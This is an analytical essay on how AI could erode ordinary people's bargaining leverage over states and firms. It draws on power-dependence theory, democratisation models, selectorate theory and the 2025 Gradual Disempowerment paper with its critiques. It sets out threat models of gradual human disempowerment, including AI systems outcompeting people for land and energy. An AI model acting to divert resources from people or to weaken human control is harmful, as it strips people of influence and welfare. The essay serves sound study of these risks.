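# Loss of human bargaining leverage as a limit on correcting structural AI harms

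## What bargaining leverage is and why remedies depend on it

Bargaining leverage is the ability to get a concession by being able to withhold something the other side needs. Nurses have leverage over a hospital that cannot find replacements, and soldiers have it over a government at war. Several recent works on artificial intelligence argue that much of the influence ordinary people have over governments and companies comes from such leverage, and that AI could remove it by doing the work, generating the taxable income and policing the streets in their place. The argument does not require an AI system to seize power or even malfunction. It is mainly about society's ability to repair the damage AI will cause, which usually depends on making somebody act differently. If governments and companies no longer needed anything from the population, people might recognize a harm and want it stopped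 but have no means of stopping it.

### Harm without a culprit

The question matters most for structural harms, which come from the way many actors and incentives interact, so removing a single malfunction or wrongdoer would not end them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued for this view of AI risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Policy discussion at the time divided the risks into accidents (a self-driving car misreads the road) and misuse (somebody fakes a video), and they objected that focusing on these categories leaves out all but the last step in the causal chain. Replacing a careless engineer or malicious user lowers the risk of an accident or misuse, but a structural risk stays roughly the same because the next person faces the same pressures. They compare it to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope matters more than whatever set the snow moving.

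In accountancy, for example, junior staff learn the profession through dull work such as checking invoices and reconciling ledgers. A firm that gives this work to an AI system saves their salaries at once. It also trains fewer of the experienced accountants the profession will want in ten years, but many of those would have left for other firms anyway. A firm that doesn't automate pays to train junior staff and then loses them to rivals. So each firm automates for sound reasons, and eventually this route into the profession closes.

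Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, formally models a related mechanism. Beginners have no savings and cannot borrow against a skill that no lender can verify or repossess, so they can only offer low-wage work on routine tasks in exchange for training. Machines that do those tasks make that work worth less. Output rises as soon as firms adopt the machines, but some beginners then learn from worse experts, good practice spreads more slowly, and total welfare across generations can fall. The best experts have too little reason to prevent this because they do not collect all the future income that their lost trainees would have earned. If automation instead frees enough of an expert's supervision time, each expert takes on more beginners and growth speeds up.

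How far any of this has happened outside the model is uncertain. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records up to June 2026. It finds that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly AI-exposed occupations was about 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed ones, mostly because firms hired fewer of them. The paper does not claim that AI caused the gap, which shrinks after accounting for education, and it finds no economy-wide displacement. A profession closed to new entrants is therefore still hypothetical, but some occupations may already be harder for young workers to enter.

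### Four steps to a remedy

Correction here means that a society notices a harm, agrees on a remedy, demands it and gets it carried out. The last step is the one that requires some people to compel others.

With the accountants, noticing means that people see one pattern in thousands of separate hiring decisions. Agreeing means settling on a response. Brookings' *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model* proposes one option, rebuilding early careers along the lines of hospital residencies. Demanding means petitions, campaigns and votes. Compelling means using a law with penalties, or another credible threat, to make firms pay for trainees when they would rather not. Zwetsloot and Dafoe similarly argue that any new norm on AI requires a common definition of the problem, agreement on where the lines are, technical ways to monitor them and the political power to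 punish those who cross them.

Fake videos, bot accounts and polarising feeds mostly threaten the first two steps, and some explanations of how humans lose power also start there. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), for instance, traces the loss to distorted public attention, which makes human deliberation look inefficient and so encourages officials to delegate more of it to machines. The leverage argument concerns only whether people can get a remedy, assuming they already see the harm, dislike it and say so.

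This fourth step is harder for structural harms than for other harms. A carmaker whose cars crash usually has its own reasons to fix them, and a court that jails a fraudster has nearly everyone's support. But to end a structural harm, somebody has to impose losses on many actors who each benefit from the present arrangement.

### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson gave leverage a precise form. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relation between two parties and is not something one of them simply has. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A:

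$$P_{ab} = D_{ba}$$

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A provides and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere, counting the cost of the alternative. AI affects dependence by giving B another source. A government may want revenue and security as much as ever, but if machines supply them at a tolerable cost, it depends less on people, even though they are as skilled and willing as before.

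Power in this sense can exist without being used, and it shows only when one party demands something the other would rather refuse. A population could therefore lose leverage for years without any event revealing the loss, and find out only when a government refused a demand it would once have had to meet.

An individual rarely has much leverage over a state or a large firm, because it can do without any one person. Emerson treats forming groups as a way for weaker parties to deny the stronger one its alternatives. An employer can replace one clerk with another, but cannot easily replace all its clerks at once if they have agreed to act together. An AI system that does clerical work gives the employer an alternative that clerks cannot remove by agreeing among themselves.

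Part of Emerson's theory complicates the division into four steps. He observed that the weaker party in an unequal relation often changes its own values so that giving in hurts less, a process he called cost reduction. People who have lost the power to compel might in time stop demanding remedies, and later stop minding the harm. The assumption that the harm stays visible and unpopular is therefore optimistic.

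This way of thinking helps explain how striking workers forced governments to build systems of labour protection. Their success is puzzling because theorists of power usually list the resources that confer it as money, prestige, armed force and the like, and people at the top of society hold nearly all of these, which implies that people at the bottom should never win anything. Frances Fox Piven raised this puzzle in a presidential address to American sociologists, published in the American Sociological Review (2008). She doubts that voice alone could have beaten the opposition such movements faced. She credits what she calls "interdependent" power, which people have because others rely on the part they play in shared institutions.

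### What states and firms need from people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways people keep large institutions roughly in line with what they want. One is explicit control, where people deliberately steer institutions through actions such as voting, suing, boycotting or striking. The other is implicit alignment, where institutions tend to serve people because they need people's work and cooperation to run. For example, a state that needs an educated workforce builds schools even if parents haven't campaigned for them.

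The two overlap. Strikes and boycotts are explicit acts, but they get their force from dependence, so a strike by people whose work nobody needs puts no pressure on their employer. Votes and lawsuits work through rules, and the dispute is mostly about whether those rules would hold if nobody in power needed the voters.

At present the needs are large:

- Work. Payments for labour come to about 60% of American GDP, a share that Kulveit and colleagues describe as remarkably stable for over a century.
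- Taxes. Personal income tax supplies almost a quarter of all tax revenue in the average member country, according to the OECD (2025), though some of it falls on capital income and pensions. This dependence is not yet shrinking. The OECD (2025), in its release on the 2024 figures, reports that social security contributions rose as a share of GDP in 26 of 36 countries in a single year, and that governments raised effective tax rates on labour.
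- Military and police service. Even totalitarian governments have needed human beings to staff their security forces, and human beings can refuse an order.
- Administration, meaning the officials who assess, inspect and judge, and who use some discretion in doing so.
- Spending. Consumers account for around 70% of American GDP on the spending side (the labour figure counts income, so the two overlap). Most of them have money to spend because they work.
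- Voluntary compliance. Governments keep order and collect taxes mainly because most people go along without coercion.

These sources of leverage would not all disappear together. Tax payments and consumer spending depend largely on work, so a collapse in demand for labour would reduce them too, unless people had other income. Military service and everyday compliance do not depend on work in the same way, so a country could automate its offices and still rely on human police.

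The accountancy example illustrates implicit alignment. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models firms in which juniors both produce output and become the next seniors. When AI raises productivity, firms may freeze junior hiring, run short of seniors some years later and then hire juniors in a rush. The route into the profession reopens without anyone compelling firms to hire, although the cohort that arrived during the freeze still loses out. Firms reopen it because they need seniors. If AI could do the seniors' work too, firms would no longer have that reason, and young people would have to get the route reopened by some other means.

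### Well provided for and unable to change anything

A society can have high welfare while its people have little bargaining leverage. In a hypothetical country of three million people, automated industry produces everything, and each resident gets a house, good medical care and an income well above today's average. An automated system allocates the housing. It moves families from town to town whenever this saves energy, and residents cannot appeal its decisions. Nine in ten residents want a right of appeal. They petition and march, and their elected parliament passes a motion in favour, but the ministry does not act on it and the moves continue. Residents cannot strike, because nobody has a job, or withhold taxes, because nobody pays any. The police are machines, so there are no human officers who could refuse to enforce the moves. If all the residents refused their income for a month, the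 government would save money.

These people live better than most people alive today but have no leverage. The American strikers of the 1930s were closer to the opposite. They lacked money and standing, but car plants, steelworks and mines could not run without them, and they won the framework of an industrial relations system.

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for cases where people keep their wealth in absolute terms while their share of influence shrinks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists a permanent form of this as a possible endpoint for civilisation, alongside extinction and collapse. Its definition requires that people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way of getting it back.

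Generous provision does not restore leverage and may reduce it. A state income makes people depend more on the state, which in Emerson's equation increases the state's power over them. Whoever pays the income then decides how long it lasts. The invented case, however, assumes the point under dispute, because its ministry can ignore its parliament without consequence.

### The argument, premise by premise

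The full argument runs as follows.

1. Some harms from AI are structural, and ending them means imposing costs on many states or firms that gain from the present arrangement. (Empirical, and open to checking case by case.)
2. States and firms have accepted costs of this sort in the past largely because they needed people's work, taxes, service and cooperation. (Empirical, a claim about history.)
3. AI will come to supply most of these things at a price that states and firms are willing to pay. (Empirical, a forecast.)
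4. A party that can get what it needs elsewhere depends less on its former supplier, who therefore loses leverage. (Conceptual, since it follows from the definition of dependence.)
5. Nothing else, whether votes, courts, moral norms or some new source of leverage, would be strong enough to make up for the loss. (Empirical, a forecast.)
6. Therefore people could notice a structural harm, agree on a remedy and demand it, and still be unable to compel anyone to carry it out.

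Premise 3 describes a possible future, not the present, as the payroll and tax figures show. It can also hold to different degrees. Leverage depends roughly on whether refusing a demand would burden the other side more than granting it, so a state that needed half as much from its citizens might still grant remedies that burden it little and resist those that burden it heavily.

The argument depends most on premise 5, which premise 2 does not establish. Someone could accept that workers and soldiers originally won the vote because states needed them, and still hold that the vote now works without that need.

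The main reply to the argument is that votes, court orders and moral convictions have force even without bargaining leverage. Officials tend to follow rules that they expect others to enforce, and many people with power do not want to abandon their fellow citizens. Rights that people won while states needed them can therefore keep protecting them after that need ends.

American history offers the reply some support. *Frances Fox Piven, Challenging Authority*, a review in Logos of one of Piven's books, notes that the constitutional amendments passed just after the Civil War were invaluable to the civil rights movement after the Second World War. The law had outlasted the circumstances that produced it by most of a century. But southern states maintained segregation for much of that time, and it took pressure to get the amendments applied. Piven credits the movement's open confrontation with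 segregation for the legislation that finally put their promises into effect. The two sides would disagree about how much of that pressure was leverage and how much was votes and conscience.

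## How dependence on people leads rulers and firms to make concessions

The right to vote was a concession that rulers in much of Europe granted reluctantly. A small, rich elite controlled the British Parliament until reforms in 1832, 1867 and 1884 extended the franchise. Redistribution followed, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% by 1927. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites extended the vote because they feared a revolution and had no other credible way to prevent one.

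### Why a promise was not enough

In *Our Argument*, a chapter of their book on democratisation, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) distinguish two kinds of political power. De jure power is what institutions allocate, such as an elected party's right to set taxes. De facto power is what a group can do to everyone else by force. People without the vote have only de facto power, and they usually hold it only briefly. To threaten a regime, they must organise and build momentum, and the army must fail to suppress them. A bad harvest, a depression or a war may bring these conditions together, but the conditions soon pass.

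An elite could respond to such a threat by giving people money, but it couldn't convince them that the payments would continue, because it would have no reason to pay once the danger had passed. This difficulty in making a credible promise is called the commitment problem. A company that promised today to share its AI profits in twenty years would face the same doubt. Extending the vote gets around the problem by giving the decision to people who want the payments to continue. Acemoglu and Robinson quote J. R. Stephens, one of the Chartists who campaigned for working men's suffrage in Britain, who called the vote "a knife and fork question" and said it meant a good coat, roof and dinner for every working man.

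In the formal model of the 2000 paper, each period is either quiet or dangerous. In a dangerous period, which occurs with probability *q*, the poor can overthrow the elite and take over the economy, though the revolution destroys part of it. In a quiet period, a revolt would gain them nothing. The elite moves first and can extend the vote permanently, pay transfers for that period only, or do neither. The poor then decide whether to revolt.

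Some invented figures show how much depends on *q*. Suppose a revolution would leave the poor 6 units a year better off, and the elite can transfer up to 10 units a year but does so only when revolution threatens. If it threatens in one year out of ten, the poor can expect transfers averaging 1 unit a year, so they will revolt unless they get the vote, which brings them 10 units every year. If it threatens in eight years out of ten, they can expect an average of 8 units, more than they would gain by revolting, so the elite keeps its power.

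A well-organised working class may receive transfers without gaining real political power. Acemoglu and Robinson apply this argument to Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe. Bismarck's government introduced a welfare state there, but an oligarchy stayed in control, and the parliament that German men elected could not appoint ministers. Britain and France, where workers were less organised, extended the franchise. German workers were better provided for because they posed a lasting threat, but in the model their transfers would have stopped if the threat had ended.

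The exact threshold at which transfers stop being enough calls for some caution, because Acemoglu and Robinson corrected this formal result in a 2018 working paper, *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction*, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) is a published comment on their correction. The historical evidence for fear of revolution doesn't depend on the formal result. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first British reform, told Parliament that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow" and that nobody opposed universal suffrage more firmly than he did. After his reform, about 813,000 people could vote in a population of some 24 million. Riots in Hyde Park preceded the reform of 1867, and Sweden's conservatives gave way in 1918 amid labour protests that they saw as a revolutionary threat.

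Acemoglu and Robinson's theory is mainly about people's power to disrupt, and a crowd can frighten a government that doesn't need it. In the theory, the elite's dependence on people's cooperation varies with their sources of income. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that turmoil may cost factory owners more than landowners, because factories require cooperation in the workplace and in trade, and that landowners are therefore readier to use force. The owner of a fully automated factory might, like a landowner, need little cooperation from workers, although a riot could still do expensive damage.

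### Whose support a ruler has to buy

Fear of revolt explains why a ruler might make concessions in a crisis, while selectorate theory addresses what rulers do the rest of the time. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) assume that a leader wants to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest number of them whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and electoral rules determine the size of the coalition. In a dictatorship, the coalition may be a small group of generals and party officials.

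Leaders can spend on public goods, which benefit everyone, or on private goods such as bribes and monopolies, which go only to their supporters. In an example from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a leader has $1,000, which would pay for a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If the leader needs only 10 supporters, each can get $100 instead, and they prefer the cash. If the leader needs more than 50, each share falls below $20, so they prefer the public good.

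A remedy for a structural harm is a public good. A law that reopened the accountancy profession to beginners, for example, would help every young person who wanted to enter, whether or not they had supported the government. Suppose a public good were worth $20 to each person in a country of a million people, or $20 million altogether. A leader with ten supporters would still turn it down to hand out $1,000 among them, because each supporter would get $100 instead of $20.

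A challenger can offer a leader's supporters more to defect, but he can't guarantee them a place after he wins, because he can then replace them with people he prefers. In the model, a defector's chance of keeping a place equals the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. With a coalition of 10 drawn from a selectorate of 1,000, that chance is 1%, so supporters stay loyal and the leader can pay them less. Leaders therefore do best with a small coalition and a large selectorate, which in practice means letting everyone vote and rigging the result.

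If machines could patrol the streets and run the ministries, a dictator might need fewer supporters, which selectorate theory implies would reduce spending on the public. In democracies, electoral rules set the size of the coalition a leader needs, and an unemployed person's vote counts as much as anyone else's. Taken at face value, the theory therefore supports the reply that voting can still give people leverage once rulers no longer need them economically. But it takes the electoral rules as given. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that leaders would prefer a smaller coalition, and they describe this as only a first step towards explaining how institutions change.

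Their model also shows how people can receive more from a leader without gaining power. When a leader has more resources, so does any challenger, and the leader has to spend more to stay in office. People outside the coalition get more public goods as a result, even though their support is no more necessary than before. A rich automated economy could improve their lives in this way without giving them any means of changing a policy.

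*Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, an article on selectorate theory in autocracies, questions how useful the theory's main concepts are where formal institutions for replacing leaders are missing or don't matter. It is often hard to identify the members of a dictator's winning coalition, let alone count them. The theory is more convincing as an account of leaders' incentives than as a way to measure any particular regime.

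### A simple model of one decision

A simple model can bring the threat of disruption and the force of votes into one calculation. It is only an illustration with invented numbers. People demand a remedy for a structural harm, and the ruler can grant it, ignore them or repress them. Five quantities matter:

- *C* is what the remedy would cost the ruler.
- *p* is the chance that people withdraw their cooperation together if the ruler ignores them.
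- *L* is the loss this withdrawal would cause.
- *R* is the cost of repression, which in this model always prevents the withdrawal.
- *D* is the penalty that votes and courts impose for refusing, whether the ruler ignores people or represses them.

Ignoring the demand costs *pL* + *D* on average, and repression costs *R* + *D*. The ruler grants the remedy when it is cheaper than both:

$$C < pL + D \quad \text{and} \quad C < R + D$$

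In the four cases below, the remedy costs 4 and the chance of a joint withdrawal is 0.3.

| Loss *L* | Repression *R* | Penalty *D* | Cost of ignoring | Cost of repressing | What the ruler does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 0 | 9 | 12 | Grants the remedy |
| 8 | 12 | 0 | 2.4 | 12 | Ignores the demand |
| 30 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 3 | Represses people |
| 8 | 12 | 3 | 5.4 | 15 | Grants the remedy |

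The ruler in the top row needs people enough to make concessions even when no law requires it. If AI takes over much of their work, the ruler's loss from ignoring them falls to 8, which is less than the loss from providing the remedy. A government that relies on income from machines would be in roughly this position, and one that relies on oil income may already be.

If surveillance and automated policing cut the cost of repression to 3, people get nothing, even though their work is worth as much as before. Protecting their jobs would not help in this case. If the loss is only 8 but voters and courts can impose a penalty of 3, the ruler again grants the remedy.

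The same calculation applies to firms. For an accountancy firm, *C* might be the cost of training juniors it doesn't need this year, *L* the fees it would lose in a stoppage, *R* the cost of bringing in replacements, and *D* a fine. An AI system that can do the staff's work reduces both *L* and *R*, because the firm can use it to limit the fees it loses in a stoppage or to replace the people who took part.

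AI could also make remedies less burdensome for rulers. Boix (2021) argues in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* that economic growth makes wealthy people more willing to tolerate taxes, since an extra dollar matters less to them. If the remedy's burden on the ruler were 2 instead of 4, the ruler would grant it even with a loss of 8 and no legal penalty, because the burden of ignoring people would be 2.4. This probably works better for remedies that cost money than for those that reduce control. In the imagined country whose housing system moves families around, a right of appeal would limit the ministry's freedom to decide, and economic growth does not obviously make officials value that freedom less.

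If *L* and *R* both fell to zero, the two conditions would reduce to *D* being greater than *C*. Votes and courts now often have to supply only part of the pressure, because leverage supplies the rest. Without leverage, they would have to outweigh the whole cost of the remedy.

### Does the penalty depend on leverage?

The bottom row of the table assumes that *D* stays at 3 after *L* has fallen to 8. Much of the disagreement about AI and political power is over whether that assumption is right. Suppose instead that rulers obey courts mainly because defying them would provoke strikes and a refusal to pay taxes. The penalty *D* might then be a tenth of *L*, which is 3 when *L* is 30 but only 0.8 when *L* is 8. The ruler would then lose 3.2 by ignoring people, which is less than he would lose by providing the remedy, so he would ignore them. The constitution and the fall in leverage are the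 same in both cases, and only the reason rulers obey the courts is different.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that democracy tends to last once people have won it because overthrowing it is costly, people have invested in parties and unions they would fight to keep, and the majority may gain more control over the army. That control could outlast the need for human workers if soldiers, or the people who command machines, keep following the law. But a union's ability to fight for democracy depends more on its members being able to disrupt something.

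Their 2000 model assumes that an elite cannot take the vote back. They acknowledge that coups happen, and the 2006 chapter explains them with the same commitment problem that explains democracy. An elite that temporarily has the army's support may seize power because it expects to lose that advantage and cannot trust the majority's promises. By the same reasoning, an elite that expected its advantage to be permanent would have less need to abolish elections, since it could get the policies it wanted anyway.

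Acemoglu and Robinson model such an outcome, which they call captured democracy, in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*. When a new constitution takes de jure power away from an elite, the elite has a reason to invest in de facto power to compensate. Democracy may survive, but the economic institutions chosen under it favour the elite, which in the simple model means that *D* shrinks even though everyone can still vote.

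Boix is more hopeful about established democracies. He argues that competition for votes gives politicians a reason to respond to new social and economic problems, including those that AI causes. This would keep *D* up even if people had no bargaining leverage, as long as politicians who lost elections still lost power. Boix expects worse results in emerging economies with weak democratic institutions.

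### Why leverage is not the same as labour share

The labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work, is an unreliable measure of their leverage because one can change without the other. Imagine a port where 50 pilots guide ships through a difficult channel and 5,000 workers move goods in the warehouses. The pilots receive 1% of the port's income and the warehouse workers 40%, but the pilots have far more leverage. If they stop work, no ship can dock and training new pilots takes years, whereas the port can replace the warehouse workers within a week.

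People's leverage over a ruler or firm depends on how much it would lose by turning to its best alternative, and this can change before anyone loses a job. Suppose a firm pays its clerks $100 million a year, and an AI system that could do the same work would cost $101 million. The firm keeps the clerks, and the labour share of income stays the same. But if the clerks went on strike indefinitely, the firm would lose only $1 million a year plus the cost of switching. The long stability of the American labour share is therefore weak evidence that workers have kept their leverage.

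A fall in the labour share is not strong evidence of lost leverage either. Boix cites older estimates that put the American share at about 64% in the postwar decades and 58% from the mid-1980s onwards, but those figures don't show how much a general stoppage would have cost in either period.

Employers can need workers as a group and still concede little to them. The factories of the first industrial revolution depended on large numbers of unskilled workers, but, as Boix describes, wages were low and the vote extended at most to well-to-do men. He attributes the absence of full democracy mainly to inequality and social conflict. The workers' weak bargaining position may also have contributed, since employers could easily replace any one of them and most workers had no union to organize a strike.

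Leverage held by a few people may do little for everyone else. Pilots, for example, could use theirs to raise their own pay and never strike over the closing of the accountancy profession. If automation left a few hundred engineers whom nobody could replace, the public could benefit from their leverage only if they were willing to take risks on its behalf. The history of strikes may show how often workers with this kind of power have helped others.

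### Acting together

The chance of a joint withdrawal, *p*, is often low because of the collective-action problem. People share the benefit of a successful protest whether or not they took part, but the losses from protesting fall on those who take part. Suppose a remedy would be worth $500 to each of a million workers, and striking would cost each of them $200. If they all struck, each would gain $300. But a worker whose own absence won't decide the result does best by staying at work while the others strike, and if enough workers reason this way, the strike doesn't happen.

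Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 model leaves out free riding by assuming that successful revolutionaries can exclude anyone who stayed at home from the wealth they seize. They note that coordination could still fail, because each person might stay at home expecting others to do so, but they set this aside too. The assumption about exclusion fits structural harms badly. If a strike reopens a profession to beginners, for example, the children of people who didn't strike can enter it as easily as anyone else. Free riding may therefore be a bigger obstacle to correcting a structural harm than to the revolutions in the model.

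In the top row of the table, if *p* fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the ruler's expected loss from ignoring people would fall from 9 to 3, and the ruler would no longer grant the remedy. The ruler would value people's cooperation as much as before, but people could not credibly threaten to withdraw it.

AI could raise or lower *p*. Boix notes that digital technology helps opposition movements coordinate but also gives governments powerful surveillance tools. Job losses might lower *p* as well as *L*, since a shared workplace is one of the easier places to organise. Unemployed people would have more time to protest and no employer to punish them for it, but their former employers would not need them back.

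### Beliefs, morals and divided elites

The simple model assumes one ruler who knows every quantity in it. Real rulers have to guess how likely people are to act together and how much harm they could do, and may guess wrong. *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) examines every case of democratisation between 1800 and 2015 and finds that some, such as Frederick VII of Denmark's acceptance of constitutional monarchy in 1848, fit theories of deliberate choice, but that most "look messier". The vote therefore did not spread only because rulers weighed threats correctly. A future government might also misjudge its dependence on people, and concede more than it needs to or refuse concessions before it can safely do so.

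This account also leaves out moral beliefs. A ruler who thinks it wrong to ignore people has another reason to make concessions, which could be enough to change the decision. Acemoglu and Robinson considered whether nineteenth-century elites extended the vote because their values had changed, and rejected this as the main explanation. They argue that Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe by the early decades of the century, but reforms came at different times in different countries and usually followed unrest.

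Acemoglu and Robinson make an exception for women's suffrage in Britain. The suffragettes organised demonstrations and attacked property, but they never posed a serious threat of revolution. The two attribute the suffragettes' success mostly to changed attitudes, and say that giving women the vote did little to redistribute money from rich to poor. If they are right, changed attitudes may be enough to win remedies that cost the powerful little, while expensive ones need more pressure. But this is only one case, and their 2006 chapter also connects women's suffrage with the change in gender roles as women entered the workforce, so economic participation may have mattered here too.

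Elites also disagree among themselves. In 1867 Lord Derby's minority Conservative government passed a reform more radical than the Liberal bill the Conservatives had helped defeat the year before. One explanation is that Benjamin Disraeli, who led the party in the House of Commons, hoped the new voters would reward it. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt this, because the reform increased the electorate by 145% in the boroughs but only 45% in the counties, where Conservative support was concentrated, and the party lost the next election. They think both parties saw reform as unavoidable and competed to shape it. Even on their account, rivalry among elites affected who got the vote and how parliamentary seats were distributed.

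Such rivalry could also give the law some force. A minister who defies a court gives his opponents a reason to attack him, and they may want his job whether or not the economy needs their voters. But they still need a way to remove him, and a majority in parliament may not be enough if he controls an automated police force.

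## The 2025 gradual-disempowerment account and the dispute over its conclusion

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues take the leverage argument further than most writers. They think humanity as a whole could permanently lose influence over its own civilisation, and might die out, without any AI system plotting against it. Several critics accept that ordinary people would lose influence but doubt that the most powerful people would.

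### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for the degree to which a system does what people want, whether the system is an AI model or a whole economy. They add that an aligned system isn't necessarily a just one. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and similar systems currently serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way through explicit control, such as voting, and through implicit alignment, since the systems need human work and thought.
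3. If the systems come to need people less, both of these weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems influence one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If several of them fail together, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and eventually unable to keep themselves alive.

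The argument that humans would lose bargaining leverage requires only the first three claims, and the other three are needed to conclude that this loss would become an existential catastrophe. The third claim is already controversial because it implies that votes and lawsuits become less effective when the economy no longer depends on voters.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that governments have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide while they still depended on people. But they argue that this dependence left people some influence, and that systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. A fully automated state might not have this limit.

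### How a state could do without its citizens

The chapter on states considers what citizens contribute by paying taxes, serving in the security forces, and making and interpreting the law. If AI did much of the work, it would also generate much of the tax revenue, and governments would have less reason to develop people's skills, as is already the case in some oil states. A government with automated forces would not have to worry about the loyalty of its soldiers and police. Those forces might also let the government predict unrest and suppress it before protesters could apply any pressure.

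Lawyers already use AI to draft contracts and analyse documents, and Kulveit and colleagues think it could go on to draft legislation, interpret it and decide cases. Fewer people could then exercise discretion. The law might also become so complicated that citizens could not use it without AI. That would weaken the courts as a source of pressure even if judges stayed independent, since a court can penalise a ministry only if somebody brings a case. AI might instead make the law easier to use for people who cannot afford a lawyer today, as long as the system advising them served their interests.

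States would have several reasons to automate anyway. They compete with other states, and AI administrators may be cheaper and work around the clock. AI systems that rulers successfully controlled would not build their own power bases or take bribes. They also would not object to orders on grounds of conscience, which would be convenient for rulers but would remove a protection for everyone else.

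### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Relative disempowerment, in which people keep their wealth but lose influence, could look like prosperity. Wages might fall towards zero as a share of national income while people lived on investments, welfare payments or a basic income. Crime might fall and public services improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law was. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence within the states around them.

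In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI systems might outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. Entertainment could be almost free while necessities that take a lot of land or energy become unaffordable. The state might treat human decisions as a security risk and remove people from its processes altogether.

The families whom an automated housing system moves from town to town are disempowered only in the relative sense. They might remain comfortable, because a very rich economy could support them at little cost. Their disempowerment would become absolute only if something led the government or the market to divert the resources that support them, such as competition from AI systems that directed wealth towards their own operations.

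### Why the economy, culture and the state might not correct one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence can spread through the same routes that might let a healthy part of society repair a failing one, such as state regulation of markets and the influence of public opinion on governments. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both government policy and attitudes to smoking. Accountancy firms that saved money by no longer training beginners could similarly spend some of it fighting a law that required them to resume training.

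Asking the state to replace lost wages could also overburden it, because people would depend on it for their income. Companies, ministries and individuals would have similar reasons to adopt AI, so it's unclear which part of society would resist doing so and correct the rest.

In an online exchange, one of the paper's authors argued that economic and cultural changes could easily reinforce each other in a way that reduces human power. A critic answered that the paper had not made clear why the three systems, which start out serving people fairly well, wouldn't instead keep one another that way. Both outcomes are possible, because close links between the systems would amplify whichever change came first. The paper doesn't establish which change that would be or how strong the links are.

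### Argument and analogy, without measurement

Kulveit and colleagues rely on reasoning, historical examples and analogies. They do not formally model how institutions respond to automation or measure any loss of influence. The nearest thing to a model is a simplified graph, inspired by another paper's simulations, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. The graph does not show what would happen to people's ability to compel change.

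"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes measures such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation, but lists them as work still to be done.

Measurement would be most useful for testing the claim, in the chapter on states, that human involvement at every level creates most of the alignment between states and the people they govern. If votes and moral convictions account for most of it instead, automation would be less harmful than Kulveit and colleagues expect. They say that the importance of implicit alignment is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it. That fairly explains the lack of direct evidence, but it also means they are guessing that human involvement accounts for most of the alignment.

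### What one of their sources found about schools

Kulveit and colleagues give mass schooling as one example of states serving people because the states need them. They write that states needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, and that universal public education can be understood as a response to this dependence. They cite two works for this, including one by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whose findings only partly fit the claim.

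Paglayan (2022), in *Education or Indoctrination?*, asked why undemocratic governments paid to educate the poor. She collected primary-school enrolment rates for 40 European and Latin American countries from 1828 to 2015 and examined how they changed after civil wars. Her estimates suggest that a civil war eventually raised enrolment by about 11 percentage points, from a prewar rate of 20%. Wars that brought liberals to power do not explain the increase.

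She then studied Chile, where the government expanded primary schooling after the civil war of 1859 and concentrated on the provinces that had rebelled. Paglayan rejects the explanation that this was a concession to the rebels. She also rules out industrial needs, wars with other countries and a postwar increase in the state's ability to raise money. Politicians' statements before and after the war indicate that it helped convince them that schools had to improve the moral character of the masses to prevent another rebellion. Frederick II of Prussia had similar aims a century earlier. He wanted rural children to learn enough that they would not steal or murder, but worried that if they learned too much they would leave for the cities to become clerks.

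These rulers depended on people mainly for their obedience, and they built schools to make it more reliable. In the simple model of a ruler's decision, such schooling lowers *p*, the chance that people withdraw their cooperation together. A state that needs its citizens may therefore weaken their ability to bargain. So schooling is a poor general example of implicit alignment, though many children presumably benefited from learning to read.

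Some cases fit the original claim better. Paglayan finds the industrial explanation most convincing in places such as the Soviet Union in the 1930s and East Asia in the 1950s. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies where the need to invest in education helped lead to democracy. But England led the Industrial Revolution and lagged behind the rest of Europe in primary education. Paglayan also accepts evidence that wars between states led to school reforms in nineteenth-century Europe, which supports the point about soldiers.

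Her pattern also has exceptions. Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools* points out that almost all white men in the United States could vote by the 1830s, when the movement for common schools began. The American Civil War did not lead to the kind of state school-building that followed internal conflicts elsewhere. The southern states did set up rudimentary school systems after the war, under pressure from newly enfranchised African Americans, who seem to have used their votes to get schools.

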